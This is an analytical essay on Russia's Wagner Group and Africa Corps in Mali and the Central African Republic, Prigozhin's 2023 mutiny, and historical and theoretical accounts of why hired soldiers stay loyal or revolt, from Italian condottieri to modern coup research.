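In late March 2022, Malian troops and their foreign allies surrounded Moura, a village in central Mali where jihadists had influence, and held it for five days. The UN human rights office later concluded that the troops and their allies had killed at least 500 people, mostly by execution, and had raped or sexually abused at least 58 women and girls. Mali's government said its forces had killed 203 terrorists. The UN report referred only to "foreign military personnel", but witnesses described white men who spoke an unfamiliar language, and Wagner was the only such force fighting alongside the army.

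Amnesty International found the same pattern on a smaller scale along the Mauritanian border between 2023 and 2025. Its summary, carried in allAfrica's *In Mali, From the Wagner Group to Africa Corps* (2026), covers seven incidents in which joint patrols deliberately killed 34 civilians, many of them herders. Survivors described electric shocks, simulated drowning and beatings with iron bars. Amnesty holds Wagner's men mainly responsible for the torture but says the Malian army was fully aware of it. The patrols also stole livestock, jewellery and blankets.

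In November 2023 Wagner helped Mali's army capture Kidal, a northern town that Tuareg separatists had dominated for most of a decade. But on 27 July 2024 separatists and fighters from JNIM, al-Qaeda's branch in the region, ambushed a column of Malian soldiers and Russians near Tinzaouaten, on the Algerian border. Russian bloggers put Wagner's dead at 20 or more, according to *Russian Wagner Mercenaries Reported Among Those Killed In Fighting In Mali*, a news report from the days after the battle.

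The true number was much higher. Death records that hackers later obtained from Russia's statistics agency list 70 Russians who died that day, according to allAfrica's *Mali Remains Strategic for Russia Despite Heavy Losses, Investigator Says* (2026). The records list 349 Russian deaths in Mali between September 2023 and September 2026. Lou Osbourn, who tracks Russian deployments, puts that at more than a tenth of the force. That share overstates the risk to an individual fighter, because men rotated in and out over the three years and more served in total than were there at any one time. Osbourn thinks the Malian army may have lost two or three times as many soldiers.

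### A force under the defence ministry

After Prigozhin died in August 2023, the defence ministry began replacing Wagner with its own force, Africa Corps. Deputy defence minister Yunus-bek Yevkurov manages it from Moscow, and a GRU general, Andrei Averyanov, oversees its operations. Wagner announced in June 2025 that it was leaving Mali, but many of its fighters signed new contracts. Ivanov, who had failed to get the gold mines, now commands the whole contingent. The Sentry estimates its strength at 1,500 or more, while The Moscow Times' *Russia's Africa Corps Deploys New Drone in Mali as Strikes Increase* (2026) gives about 2,500.

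State control brought better equipment. The first big convoy to Mali, in January 2025, had about 60 armoured combat vehicles and nearly 50 support vehicles, far more than Wagner had ever received there. The vehicles arrived by sea in neighbouring Guinea, at a terminal that the Russian aluminium company Rusal uses. The American research group C4ADS (2026) has since identified 75 supply flights to Russian forces in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger over 19 months, many of them through Libya.

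Africa Corps was more cautious than Wagner. Wagner's men used to leave their bases as soon as they heard that JNIM was moving, but Africa Corps commanders had to wait for Ivanov's approval. After a bomb destroyed part of a convoy near Anefif in November 2025, Mali's defence minister, Sadio Camara, and the northern commander, a Wagner veteran, wanted to respond with a large operation. Ivanov thought it was too risky, and the men stayed where they were. One Malian officer told The Sentry that he welcomed the new discipline, while some former Wagner fighters found it frustrating.

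JNIM took advantage of this caution. In September 2025 it began stopping fuel deliveries to the capital, Bamako, and in the first months it destroyed more than 100 tankers. Africa Corps mostly stayed in its bases, at first because it lacked orders and then because it lacked fuel for its aircraft. Meanwhile, JNIM's fighters switched from motorcycles to pickup trucks with heavier weapons, which made them harder to dislodge without air support.

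On 25 April 2026 JNIM and the Tuareg-led Azawad Liberation Front attacked Bamako, Kidal and several other towns at once. They killed Camara, who had been Wagner's main contact in the government, at Kati, the garrison town outside the capital. At least 43 Russians died that day. Nadawa (2026), in *Sahel*, writes that the Russians in Kidal negotiated their withdrawal and left behind armoured vehicles, ammunition and a control station for Mali's Turkish drones. Nadawa also compares the 2,500 Russians with the UN mission they had in effect replaced, which had more than 11,700 soldiers and could not secure the country either.

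After this defeat, Africa Corps relied more on air power, including Lancet drones, which explode on impact. The Moscow Times reports that air and drone strikes in Mali have more than doubled since April and that recorded deaths from them have risen by almost 150 percent. Russian troops also began escorting fuel shipments. On 14 September the government announced that more than 900 tankers had reached Bamako in a single convoy. On 6 October Malian and Russian forces re-entered Kidal without a fight after the separatists withdrew, which the separatists blamed on Russian air strikes.

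Mali may now be paying with mining rights, as Wagner had once hoped. A digest from allAfrica (2026) repeats a claim that the government pays for the escorts with mining concessions and gold-refining deals. The claim has passed through several publications, and none of them names a concession, so it needs better evidence. But Russia is probably still asking for mining rights, since, according to The Sentry, it chose one of its new bases partly because it was near a gold mine.

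Garofalo (2026), in *Mounting Insurgent Pressure Tests Russia’s Africa Corps Strategy in Mali*, judges that Africa Corps is still strong in combat but struggles to turn that strength into lasting control of territory. This seems fair, given that it needed huge convoys just to supply Mali's capital. It has arguably done better at keeping rulers in power, which is probably what the military governments of Mali and Niger care about most. Mali's government survived the April offensive, and in August Russian troops in neighbouring Niger helped the presidential guard retake a base from mutinous soldiers.

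Civilians have seen little improvement. Amnesty knows of no legal proceedings over any abuse of civilians by government forces since 2023. According to Human Rights Watch, a raid on the village of Bombori on 10 July 2026 killed nine men, six of them shot as they tried to run away. Members of Africa Corps are among those accused. Victims' families interviewed by The Sentry used the names Wagner and Africa Corps interchangeably. It is easier to say which government is responsible when a defence ministry formally commands the force, but neither Russia nor Mali has shown any interest in prosecuting its own men.

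### Why Wagner kept the Central African Republic

Moscow could take over in Mali because it had been paying for most of the force. But in the Central African Republic, Wagner had its own gold and a president who depended on it. Officials there told the Associated Press in August 2025 that Russia wanted to replace Wagner with Africa Corps and be paid in cash, while the government preferred to keep Wagner and pay in minerals.

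Wagner seems to have won most of that argument. *Wagner and Africa Corps figure out how to work together* (Africa Intelligence, 2026) reports that the two forces reached a compromise by September 2026. Men led by Dmitri Sytyi, who runs the Russian cultural centre in Bangui, would keep their security and business contracts, and Africa Corps would reduce its presence in the capital. *Centrafrique : Wagner et Africa Corps se partagent le terrain* (Kouadio, 2026) describes the same deal but takes the terms from Africa Intelligence, so they come from only one source.

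It is unclear who leads what remains of Wagner. 24 Канал (2026), a Ukrainian news site, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Prigozhin's son Pavel heads several hundred former fighters who trade in tramadol, an opioid that combatants take as a stimulant. Pavel and Sytyi may run different parts of the business. Coșlea (2026), in *În interiorul ultimului bastion Wagner din Africa*, calls the group a state within a state.

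Moscow still has ways to apply pressure. In late October, Touadéra went to a summit there, and two of Wagner's local contacts lost their places in his delegation at the last minute, according to Africa Intelligence's *Two Wagner contacts dropped from Moscow delegation* (2026). But Russia also has a practical reason to leave Wagner alone. Cargo planes registered in the Central African Republic, which Wagner has used to move fighters and weapons around the continent, now help supply Africa Corps in West Africa.

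## Wagner's march toward Moscow in June 2023

In Ukraine, Wagner had less independence than in Africa and relied on the Russian state even for recruits and shells. During the war there, Yevgeny Prigozhin fell out with the defence ministry. On 23 June 2023 he sent his men into Russia to confront the ministry's leaders. The march lasted about a day, and Prigozhin died two months later.

### Soldiers from the prisons

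Wagner was at first too small for a big war. Leaked records from 2021 contain no more than 9,000 names, and most of its men stayed in Africa after the full-scale invasion began. Advertising didn't bring in enough recruits, so in July 2022 Wagner turned to the prisons. It offered convicts pay, a pardon after six months at the front, and compensation for their families if they died. Bellingcat's *How Wagner Gave Three Russian Crime Bosses from the 90s a New Lease of Death* (2023) quotes Prigozhin telling inmates at one prison that Wagner would execute anyone who changed his mind on arrival, and that they had "five minutes to decide". Only the president can grant a pardon in Russia, so Putin must have approved the scheme.

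Mediazona's *The price of Bakhmut* (2024), an investigation with the BBC's Russian service, used leaked records of Wagner's payments to the families of its dead. Each convict had a numbered tag that identified his prison, and the journalists used these numbers to work out that Wagner had recruited at least 48,000 prisoners. Most were sent to assault the city of Bakhmut, in Donbas, after about two weeks of training. Wagner gave many of them call signs that are hard to say over a radio, such as "Rehydron" and "Comedur", probably because nobody expected them to live long enough to need them. Between July 2022 and June 2023 Wagner lost 19,547 men at Bakhmut, including 17,175 prisoners, more than a third of those it had recruited.

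The death payments came to about 108 billion roubles, close to what Putin later said the state had spent on Wagner's insurance.

In mid-June 2023 Prigozhin said that 32,000 convicts had finished their service and gone home. The Moscow Times' *32,000 Russian Ex-Convicts Return Home After Fighting* (2023) suggested this was exaggerated, because the prisoners' rights activist Olga Romanova believed some 30,000 had died. Mediazona's figures imply about 31,000 survivors, a few of whom still had weeks to serve, so his figure was close. Most of the surviving convicts had therefore left before the mutiny. The men who drove toward Moscow were probably mostly professionals, with some former prisoners who had signed up again.

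Prigozhin lost his main source of new men in February 2023, when Wagner stopped recruiting prisoners and the defence ministry began taking them for its own units.

### Shells and contracts

Prigozhin also depended on the ministry for ammunition. He accused the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of withholding it. On 4 May a Telegram channel posted a video in which he stood among dozens of his dead fighters and swore at both men by name. The next day he threatened to pull Wagner out of Bakhmut on 10 May, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2023). He stayed, and on 20 May he announced that Wagner had taken the city.

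After that the ministry needed Prigozhin less. Ukraine began a counteroffensive in June, and the regular army held its lines without Wagner. Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan, two Russian journalists writing for the American research institute CEPA, argue that this weakened Prigozhin's bargaining position just as the ministry was trying to bring him under control.

On 10 June Shoigu ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with the ministry by 1 July. Prigozhin's press office published a document that also required Wagner's commanders to report their numbers and ammunition stocks by 15 June, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Voluntary (but compulsory) contracts* (2023). Prigozhin said that Wagner would sign nothing with Shoigu. He expected that if the ministry cut off Wagner's weapons, the generals would come back pleading for help when the front got into trouble. He refused again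 after Putin publicly backed the contracts, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Prigozhin again says Wagner won’t sign contracts with Russia’s MoD* (2023). Other units signed quickly. Akhmat, the force of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov, did so on 12 June, and ten days later the ministry announced that more than 20 units had signed, according to The Moscow Times' *20 Russian Volunteer Units Sign Military Contracts* (2023).

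One Wagner commander told Novaya Gazeta Europe that the group was deliberately kept without legal status because it served as Putin's own counterweight to the ministry. A contract would have ended that arrangement and left Prigozhin with little to bargain with. Jack Watling adds in his RUSI commentary that the Kremlin was telling state enterprises to set up their own military companies, so Wagner would soon have been one of many. Most of Ukraine's volunteer battalions had accepted a similar demand, but several of their founders had seats in parliament, while Prigozhin held no public office.

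### Twenty-four hours

On 23 June Prigozhin released a video saying that the official reasons for invading Ukraine were false. That evening he accused the defence ministry of firing missiles at a Wagner camp and announced a "march for justice". He later said the attack had killed about 30 people. The ministry denied the attack, and a war correspondent who examined Wagner's video of the damage saw no obvious craters. Control Risks, a consultancy, thought it credible, though unproven, that Wagner had staged the strike. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, opened a criminal case and called on Wagner's fighters to arrest Prigozhin.

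Prigozhin's men crossed from occupied Ukraine into Russia during the night. The Insider, a Russian investigative site, reported that border guards and National Guard troops at one border post surrendered. By early morning Wagner held the military headquarters from which Russia ran much of the war, in Rostov-on-Don, a southern city of more than a million people. There Prigozhin met Yunus-bek Yevkurov, a deputy defence minister, and Vladimir Alekseyev, the deputy head of military intelligence, who had overseen Wagner's development for years.

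Another force drove north along the M4 motorway toward Moscow in an estimated 1,000 vehicles. It moved among civilian traffic and used mobile anti-aircraft weapons to shoot down at least six helicopters and an Il-22M command plane. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported that 13 airmen were killed. Air strikes on the column destroyed one armoured vehicle, two pickups and a truck. Further north, officials sent excavators to dig up the road.

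At 10 a.m. Putin gave a televised speech, which Meduza's *‘We’re faced with a betrayal’* (2023) translates in full. He called the mutiny a stab in the back, compared it with 1917 and promised "inevitable punishment" for those who had prepared it. He didn't name Prigozhin. He said the fighters had been deceived or threatened, and he urged them to stop.

Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, said that Putin called him ten minutes later. Meduza's *‘They’ll squash you like a bug’* (2023) compiles his account from nine news reports. Lukashenko said that Moscow had already decided to kill Prigozhin and that he advised Putin to talk first. He reached Prigozhin at 11 a.m., and they spent the first half-hour swearing. Prigozhin demanded Shoigu and Gerasimov, but Lukashenko told him that he would get neither man and that Putin would not even speak to him by phone. After 4 p.m. Prigozhin accepted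 the terms but feared that the authorities would kill his men once they stopped. Lukashenko guaranteed their safety and persuaded the FSB's director, Alexander Bortnikov, to take Prigozhin's call. The column turned round that evening, and at about 11 p.m. Wagner began leaving Rostov, where a crowd cheered.

Lukashenko may well have exaggerated his part. Wilson Center's *Prigozhin's Escapade* saw no reason to trust reports that he had led the talks. It mentions Alexei Dyumin, a friend of Prigozhin's and then governor of the Tula region just south of Moscow, as another possible negotiator. Watling thinks negotiations went on through Alekseyev in Rostov while the column was moving. Lukashenko probably did help, since Putin publicly thanked him, but the full terms of the deal have never come out.

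### How many men, and how close to Moscow

Most accounts say the column halted about 200 kilometres from Moscow, but that figure comes from Prigozhin. Wagner's northernmost confirmed location is the village of Krasnoye, which The Insider puts 380 kilometres from Moscow's ring road. Other estimates of the distance to the city are closer to 330 kilometres. Some vehicles may have gone further without being filmed.

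Prigozhin also said that he had 25,000 men. The Wilson Center's account, based on phone footage of the march, gives a guess of no more than 5,000 to 7,000 heading for Moscow. The National Interest's *Why Prigozhin Blinked* gives about 5,000 for the northern convoy, and British intelligence reportedly estimated 8,000 for the whole operation, including Rostov. According to The Loop's *The downfall of Prigozhin*, Wagner had some 20,000 fighters, and only a minority took part. The lower figures also fit the number of vehicles, assuming five to seven men in each. Prigozhin's figure probably included everyone he thought he commanded.

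Many of Wagner's men had no warning of the mutiny, and at least a few on the march seem to have had second thoughts. A Russian court later convicted a Wagner fighter of shooting two comrades near Voronezh. He said all three had deserted the column and the other two were planning to kill him.

### A coup, a rescue or a negotiation

Igor Girkin, a former Russian intelligence officer who had fought in Donbas, called the march a coup on the day it happened. Prigozhin had openly suggested Mikhail Mizintsev, a general who later joined Wagner, as defence minister, and Sergei Surovikin, who had briefly commanded the war in Ukraine, as Gerasimov's replacement. The Conversation argues that Wagner's men moved too quickly and precisely to have been improvising. Western officials later told The Wall Street Journal that Prigozhin had planned to capture Shoigu and Gerasimov during their visit to southern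 Russia, but had to start early because the FSB found out.

But this was a plan to remove two officials, and Prigozhin never named anyone to replace Putin. The British military historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted by RFE/RL, did not consider it a coup in the usual sense of arresting or killing a ruler and installing another. Control Risks thinks Prigozhin must at least have considered a coup when he saw how easily his men were advancing. That is plausible, but he did nothing to carry one out.

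Prigozhin more likely wanted to keep his company. He marched a week before the contract deadline, after refusing to sign for almost two weeks. In a statement on 26 June, which appears in The Spectator's *Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin breaks his silence*, he said that Wagner had been due to cease to exist on 1 July and that he had acted to save it. He said only about 2 percent of his fighters had agreed to join the army. The deadline was real, though his denial that he wanted to overthrow Putin proves little, because by then he had good reason to deny it.

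Soldatov and Borogan compare Prigozhin to the condottieri of Renaissance Italy, who renegotiated their contracts in the middle of a war, when the prince needed them most. The comparison is compatible with his wanting to save the company. It explains why he seized the headquarters that ran the war, which gave him something to trade, and why he accepted a deal that gave him no power. He seems to have misjudged Putin, who refused to talk to him and called the mutiny treason on national television. After that, it was very hard for Prigozhin to get his old arrangement back.

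A few pro-Kremlin commentators suggested that the mutiny was staged, perhaps to mislead Ukraine. Meduza's *Just the beginning of the end of the beginning* (2023) reports the political scientist Alexander Baunov's reply that Putin had never needed a performance to justify his decisions, and that officials and propagandists were visibly lost. Putin also seems unlikely to have sacrificed 13 airmen and a scarce command plane for a staged mutiny.

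### Why the army stayed out of it

Hardly any combat troops were available between Rostov and Moscow, because Russia had sent them to Ukraine. The National Guard had a few anti-tank weapons at its checkpoints, but many checkpoints had nothing heavier than a grenade launcher that was useless against tanks. This shortage helps explain why Wagner met so little resistance on the ground along the motorway, but less so in Rostov, where there were plenty of soldiers. According to pro-war Telegram channels cited by The Insider, at least four air crews did not fire because there were civilian vehicles nearby. Viktor Alksnis, an aviation colonel, found this hard to believe, since Russian pilots had shown no such concern for civilians in Mariupol.

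Senior officers also had reason to wait. Soldatov and Borogan think the generals in Rostov must have wondered whether Prigozhin could still reach Putin directly. If they opened fire and the two men then reconciled, Putin might blame the generals for the bloodshed. Prigozhin did get a deal that same day, so their caution probably helped their careers.

Some officers agreed with Prigozhin about Shoigu. Komin (2023), in *Who Was Prigozhin Counting On to Back His Failed Mutiny?*, describes a group who had risen under the previous defence minister and owed Shoigu nothing, and likens their response to a "go slow" strike. Following orders slowly carried little risk, but joining Prigozhin meant openly betraying Putin, who had already taken the ministry's side. Surovikin, the general Prigozhin most admired, recorded a video telling Wagner to stop. No army unit defected as a whole. Prigozhin mentioned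 two soldiers who had joined him, and both died.

Watling has a good explanation of why more powerful people didn't exploit the crisis. Wagner, military intelligence and the regular army had come to overlap so much that many of Wagner's personnel also worked for the security services. No faction in the Kremlin could predict which side its own men would take if a real fight began. Whoever moved first might bring down the government but could not be confident of surviving, let alone of replacing Putin. Each faction was therefore safer with Putin in charge, even though he had just lost control of a major city.

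### Why Prigozhin stopped

Prigozhin said he halted after his leading squad had set up its artillery and studied the ground ahead, when it became obvious that a lot of blood would be shed. He presented the decision as patriotism, but it also made military sense. Lukashenko said Moscow had prepared a defence line outside the city, calling up even cadets, and had 10,000 men in and around the Kremlin.

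The National Interest argues that Wagner could still have captured Moscow quickly but could not have held a city of 13 million people. A quick capture seems optimistic, since Wagner had about 5,000 men and would have lost the advantage of surprise and an open road. David Sharp, a military analyst quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian security officers had no desire to fight Wagner mercenaries* (2023), calls the outcome an honourable surrender by Prigozhin, who saw that the regular army was not rushing to join him. Waiting also gave the government time to bring troops back from the front. The security services had reportedly threatened the families of Wagner's leaders, which may also have influenced him. He had no allies, so a promise of safety was probably the best offer he could get.

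### What happened to Wagner

Putin tried to separate the fighters from their leader. In a speech on 26 June, translated in Meduza's *‘We know the vast majority of Wagner fighters are patriots’* (2023), he said that the organisers had used most of the men without their knowledge. He said the men could sign a contract with the defence ministry or another state agency, go home, or move to Belarus. The FSB closed the criminal case the next day, although, as The Insider points out, Russian law treats armed rebellion as a completed crime from the moment it begins.

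On 29 June Putin met Prigozhin and 35 Wagner commanders at the Kremlin. He later told the newspaper Kommersant that he had offered to keep them together under one of their own officers. By his account, many of them nodded, but Prigozhin, who was sitting in front and could not see them, said that the men disagreed. Putin had an obvious interest in telling the story this way, but he had correctly identified Prigozhin's problem. Thousands of men had followed Prigozhin against the Defence Ministry, but he could not supply them without it. By 12 July, according to the ministry, Wagner had handed over more than 2,000 pieces of military equipment and about 20,000 small arms. Wagner remained independent only in places like the Central African Republic.

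On 19 July, in Belarus, Prigozhin told his men to prepare for a "new journey to Africa" (Fortune, *Prigozhin reemerges in Belarus preparing for ‘new journey to Africa’*, 2023). On 23 August his private jet crashed on its way from Moscow to St Petersburg, killing all ten people on board, including Dmitry Utkin, Wagner's first field commander. American officials suspected a deliberate explosion. The Kremlin denied involvement, and Putin later suggested that hand grenades had exploded inside the plane. Nobody has published proof of who was responsible, but Putin had the clearest motive, and an accident exactly two months after the mutiny would be a remarkable coincidence.

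Two days after the crash, Putin ordered members of volunteer units to swear loyalty to Russia and obedience to their commanders. In September he asked Andrei Troshev, the officer he had wanted to lead Wagner, to help organise volunteer units under the defence ministry. A law passed at the end of the year allowed the National Guard, which was also getting tanks and other heavy weapons, to form its own volunteer units. Some of Wagner's former fighters joined these forces, some joined Akhmat or Africa Corps, and others went home. Putin removed Shoigu from the defence ministry in May 2024, eleven months after Prigozhin marched to demand his dismissal.

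## Why hired soldiers obey, hold back or change sides

Niccolò Machiavelli, a former official of the Florentine republic, called mercenaries "useless and dangerous" in *The Prince*, written around 1513, and argued that they would ruin any ruler who relied on them. He thought a small wage was enough to make men enlist but not enough to make them willing to die, so they served happily until a war started. He didn't think a better captain would help, because an incompetent one would lose the war and an able one would pursue his own greatness, perhaps at his employer's expense.

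Machiavelli's best examples were two Italian captains. Francesco Sforza fought for Milan against Venice, won the battle of Caravaggio in 1448, then allied himself with the Venetians and made himself duke of Milan. Francesco Carmagnola won a major victory for Venice over Milan but then seemed reluctant to fight. The Venetians expected no more conquests from him but feared losing what they had if they dismissed him, so they executed him in 1432.

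Machiavelli wanted rulers to arm their own subjects instead of hiring soldiers, and he had already organised a militia of Tuscan countrymen for Florence. In 1512 the militia fled when Spanish troops stormed the town of Prato. The Florentine republic fell within weeks, and Machiavelli lost his job.

### How Italian cities managed their captains

The British historian Michael Mallett thought that Machiavelli had misled later writers about the fifteenth century. In a chapter that appears online as Weapons and Warfare's *Medieval Mercenaries* (2019), he lists seven leading captains. He writes that only Sforza became a ruler and only Carmagnola died for suspected disloyalty. That is not quite right, since another of the seven, Braccio da Montone, ruled Perugia for several years. But many captains stayed with one employer for a long time. Jacopo dal Verme, for example, commanded Milan's forces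 for thirty years.

Venice gave its captains good reasons to stay. It extended their contracts from a summer's campaign to a full year and later to two or three years. It gave them land and permanent quarters, sent officials to inspect their companies, and recognised that regular pay kept them faithful. *The golden age of mercenaries* (Leeson and Piano, 2020) adds that Venice granted pensions that also covered a captain's heirs. He would presumably have lost these if he changed sides. According to *The organization and administration of the Venetian army* (Mallett and Hale, 2009), the state also took over many of the support services that companies had once run themselves. When a captain died or lost his post, Venice often kept his men and chose their new commander, as it did with many of the troops of Michele Attendolo, the cousin whom Sforza had beaten at Caravaggio.

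Florence preferred contracts of four to six months, which historians long took as a sign of a disorganised army. But Caferro (2017), in *The Florentine Army in the Age of the Companies of Adventure*, found in the city's archives that Florence kept rehiring captains who served well, some for more than a decade. Under a code of 1337, officials inspected men and equipment two days after payday and deducted fines from the soldiers' wages. Foreign soldiers also needed a guarantor. Although short contracts let Florence drop bad soldiers, they did little to keep good ones from leaving. A German captain, Gottfried Roher, served the city continuously from 1334 to 1354, then joined a freelance company that extorted a large bribe from Florence.

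These methods did not always work. Mallett and Hale (1984) concede in *Soldiers and the state* that Venice suffered treachery and had little success in punishing it. Cliff Rogers, reviewing Mallett's main book for De Re Militari, finds the case generally well made but thinks Mallett played down real differences between hired companies and a royal standing army. Nathan Albright, who also reviewed the book for De Re Militari, takes from it that pay was often late and that Florence was the least faithful employer among the major states. Machiavelli may have wrongly generalized about mercenaries from the faults of Florence, his own city.

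### Carthage's unpaid army

Machiavelli also mentioned Carthage, the North African city that lost a long war with Rome over Sicily in 241 BC. The Greek historian Polybius wrote the main account of what followed. About 20,000 soldiers, mostly foreigners and Libyan subjects, came back from Sicily expecting their overdue pay. Carthage let the whole army assemble and then asked the men to accept less than they were owed, when it could have paid each group as it landed and sent it home.

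The soldiers marched to Tunis, within sight of Carthage. When Carthage began to give way, the soldiers raised their demands. Gisco, a general they trusted, finally arrived with money and started to pay them. But Mathos and Spendius, two men who had led the protests, feared that Carthage would punish them once the others had gone home. They persuaded the army to seize Gisco and the money. Libyan towns, which Carthage had taxed heavily during the war, joined the revolt, and Carthage took more than three years to defeat it.

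The army had a real grievance, which Carthage made far more dangerous by putting all the angry men in one camp. Carthage also had no more work for most of them, so they had little to gain from patience.

### The price of loyalty

The principal-agent problem is worse with soldiers than with most employees. A payer can rarely see how hard a soldier is trying. At Homestead, for example, some of the Pinkertons hid under mattresses during the battle. The payer also can't see what a recruit intends to do later. If he doesn't pay his soldiers, they can take the treasury, an option a clerk doesn't have. Leeson and Piano note that Italian cities struggled to enforce contracts against their captains because the captains were the cities' means of enforcement. Tallett and Trim (2012), in *The transformation of army organisation in early-modern western Europe, c. 1500–1789*, think that early modern states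 found it harder to maintain and manage their armies than to fight wars.

A simple condition can illustrate when loyalty pays. The numbers below are invented. A soldier stays loyal if

w/(1 − d) ≥ pG + (1 − p)L

In this formula, w is his pay per period, and d is the weight he gives to the next period compared with this one. The left side is the value of keeping the job indefinitely. On the right, p is the chance that a revolt succeeds, G is what he gains if it does, and L is his payoff if it fails, which is usually negative.

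Suppose d is 0.9, which makes a steady job worth ten times one period's pay. A successful revolt gives the soldier G = 500, and a failed one gives him L = −50. If a revolt has a 10 percent chance of success, it is worth 50 − 45 = 5 to him, and pay of 0.5 per period is enough to keep him loyal. If the chance is 50 percent, the revolt is worth 250 − 25 = 225, and the pay needed rises to 22.5. A fivefold increase in the chance of success therefore raises the pay needed 45 times. Below about a 9 percent chance, fear of punishment would keep him loyal even without pay.

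A soldier who doubts that the job will last needs a higher wage. If his doubts lower d to 0.5, the job is worth only two periods' pay, and the lowest sufficient wage at a 10 percent chance of success rises from 0.5 to 2.5. Longer contracts could therefore have saved Venice money. The condition leaves out conscience, friendship and belief in a cause, as well as the common choice of neither fighting properly nor rebelling.

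*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) analyses a similar bargain between a rich elite and the army it needs to prevent democracy. A stronger army is better at repression but also better at seizing power. The elite can give up repression and let democracy come, build an army and pay it enough to make a coup unattractive (an efficiency wage), or build the army, pay less and accept the risk. The last choice is sometimes rational, so a paymaster whose army is disloyal was not necessarily poor or foolish. Oil or minerals make control of the government more valuable, which raises G, but they also give the elite more money for wages.

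In the model, a new democracy may want to buy off its soldiers by promising future pay, but they doubt the promise because they expect the government to cut the army as soon as it can. A foreign threat makes the promise more believable, because the government will still need them. Carthage's peace with Rome made its promises less believable by reducing its need for soldiers. Private employers often have the same problem, since an employer who wins a strike no longer needs most of his guards.

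### What soldiers expect one another to do

A revolt's chance of success depends mainly on how many other soldiers join it or stand aside, and each of them is guessing what the rest will do. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh built a theory of coups on this point, using 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He treats a coup as a coordination game in which each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*).

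Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said that their own politics had little to do with which side they took in a coup. They felt that self-interest and responsibility for their men required them to join the likely winner, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017). Singh therefore advises plotters who capture a radio station to announce that they have already won and that nearly everyone supports them, rather than explain their grievances, because officers who believe the announcement will help make it true. Coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, partly because generals have more influence over what other officers hear and believe.

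Singh's account of the failed Soviet coup of 1991 shows how a weaker side can benefit when commanders expect their soldiers to disobey. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, who spread claims that troops were deserting in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would disobey, and they cancelled the attack on parliament. The generals who waited to see how Prigozhin's mutiny turned out made a similar calculation.

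Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters wait until the odds justify the risk of hanging, so a success rate of one half mostly reflects how much risk they will accept, not the chances of any group of discontented soldiers. In his model the winners purge the losers, which gives undecided soldiers a reason to join early. This is plausible when one side is clearly ahead, but when nobody can tell who is winning, an officer may find it safer to avoid contact with both sides.

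The military historian Danny Orbach accepts most of Singh's theory but thinks it neglects ideology. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive. In Japan in 1936, a rebellion by young officers collapsed after the emperor ordered the army to put it down. These cases fit Singh's theory better than Orbach allows, since officers used ideology to predict what other soldiers would do. Orbach's objection to Singh's claim that civilians hardly matter is stronger. In Turkey in 2016, rebels captured a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and all of them predate mobile phones.

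### When troops refuse to fire

Most research on coups ignores unarmed resistance, according to ICNC's *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017), but scholars of mass protest have studied it more closely. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent ones succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. Some of this correlation probably runs the other way, because soldiers also abandon governments that are already losing.

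Obedience can end quickly, as it did in Petrograd in 1917. On 26 February, by the old Russian calendar, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on demonstrators. They talked it over that night, and each man learned that his comrades also wanted to refuse. In the morning, though their orders and pay had not changed, they would not go out again. They killed their commander and persuaded neighbouring units to join them, and the tsar abdicated within days.

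In *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (2013), Sharon Erickson Nepstad compared the Arab uprisings of 2011 and argued that troops' choices depended on what they received from the regime and whether they expected it to survive. Egypt's army let President Mubarak fall, while Bahrain's forces stayed loyal to the king and cleared the protesters' camp. Most of Bahrain's citizens are Shia Muslims, but its rulers are Sunni. Its security forces were also overwhelmingly Sunni and included many recruits from other Arab countries and Pakistan. Few of these men had relatives in the crowd, and the foreigners could expect to lose their jobs if the monarchy fell.

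### Outsiders, rivals and accomplices

Rulers used outsiders for this purpose long before Bahrain did. The thirteenth-century emperor Frederick II settled 35,000 to 40,000 Muslims around Lucera in southern Italy and drew 5,000 to 6,000 archers from them. They depended on his protection in a Christian country, and the pope, his main enemy, had no religious authority over them.

Leeson and Piano think the same reasoning explains why Italian rulers hired mercenaries despite their bad reputation. Foreign mercenaries might desert or plunder the countryside, but citizens had political aims and might depose the ruler, as Florence's militia did in 1250. In their model, a ruler weighs the wealth that mercenaries would cost him against the number of citizens who oppose him. If an all-mercenary army would cost him half his wealth, he uses only citizens when at least two-thirds of them support him, and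 fills half the army with mercenaries when half of them do.

The theory fits stable Venice, which mostly used citizens until the late fourteenth century, and unstable Florence, where mercenaries made up 98 percent of the cavalry sent against Pisa in 1341. It fits Florence in 1302 less well. One faction had just won a civil war, yet by Caferro's figures non-Florentine infantry made up only about 15 percent of the army it sent against Pistoia. Allies may have supplied more foreigners. Sforza also fits less well, since he took over the state that had hired him. But he had married the last duke's daughter, which gave him a local stake that most mercenaries lacked.

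Many rulers also divide their forces and let the parts watch one another, though few private buyers can afford a second force for this. Wikipedia's *Coup d'état* lists the practice among the usual defences against coups, along with appointing relatives and members of favoured ethnic groups, and says such measures make armies worse at fighting. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) that rival units make coup attempts less likely to succeed but don't seem to deter them. Setting up a new unit can provoke an attempt, because the existing army sees a threat to its position.

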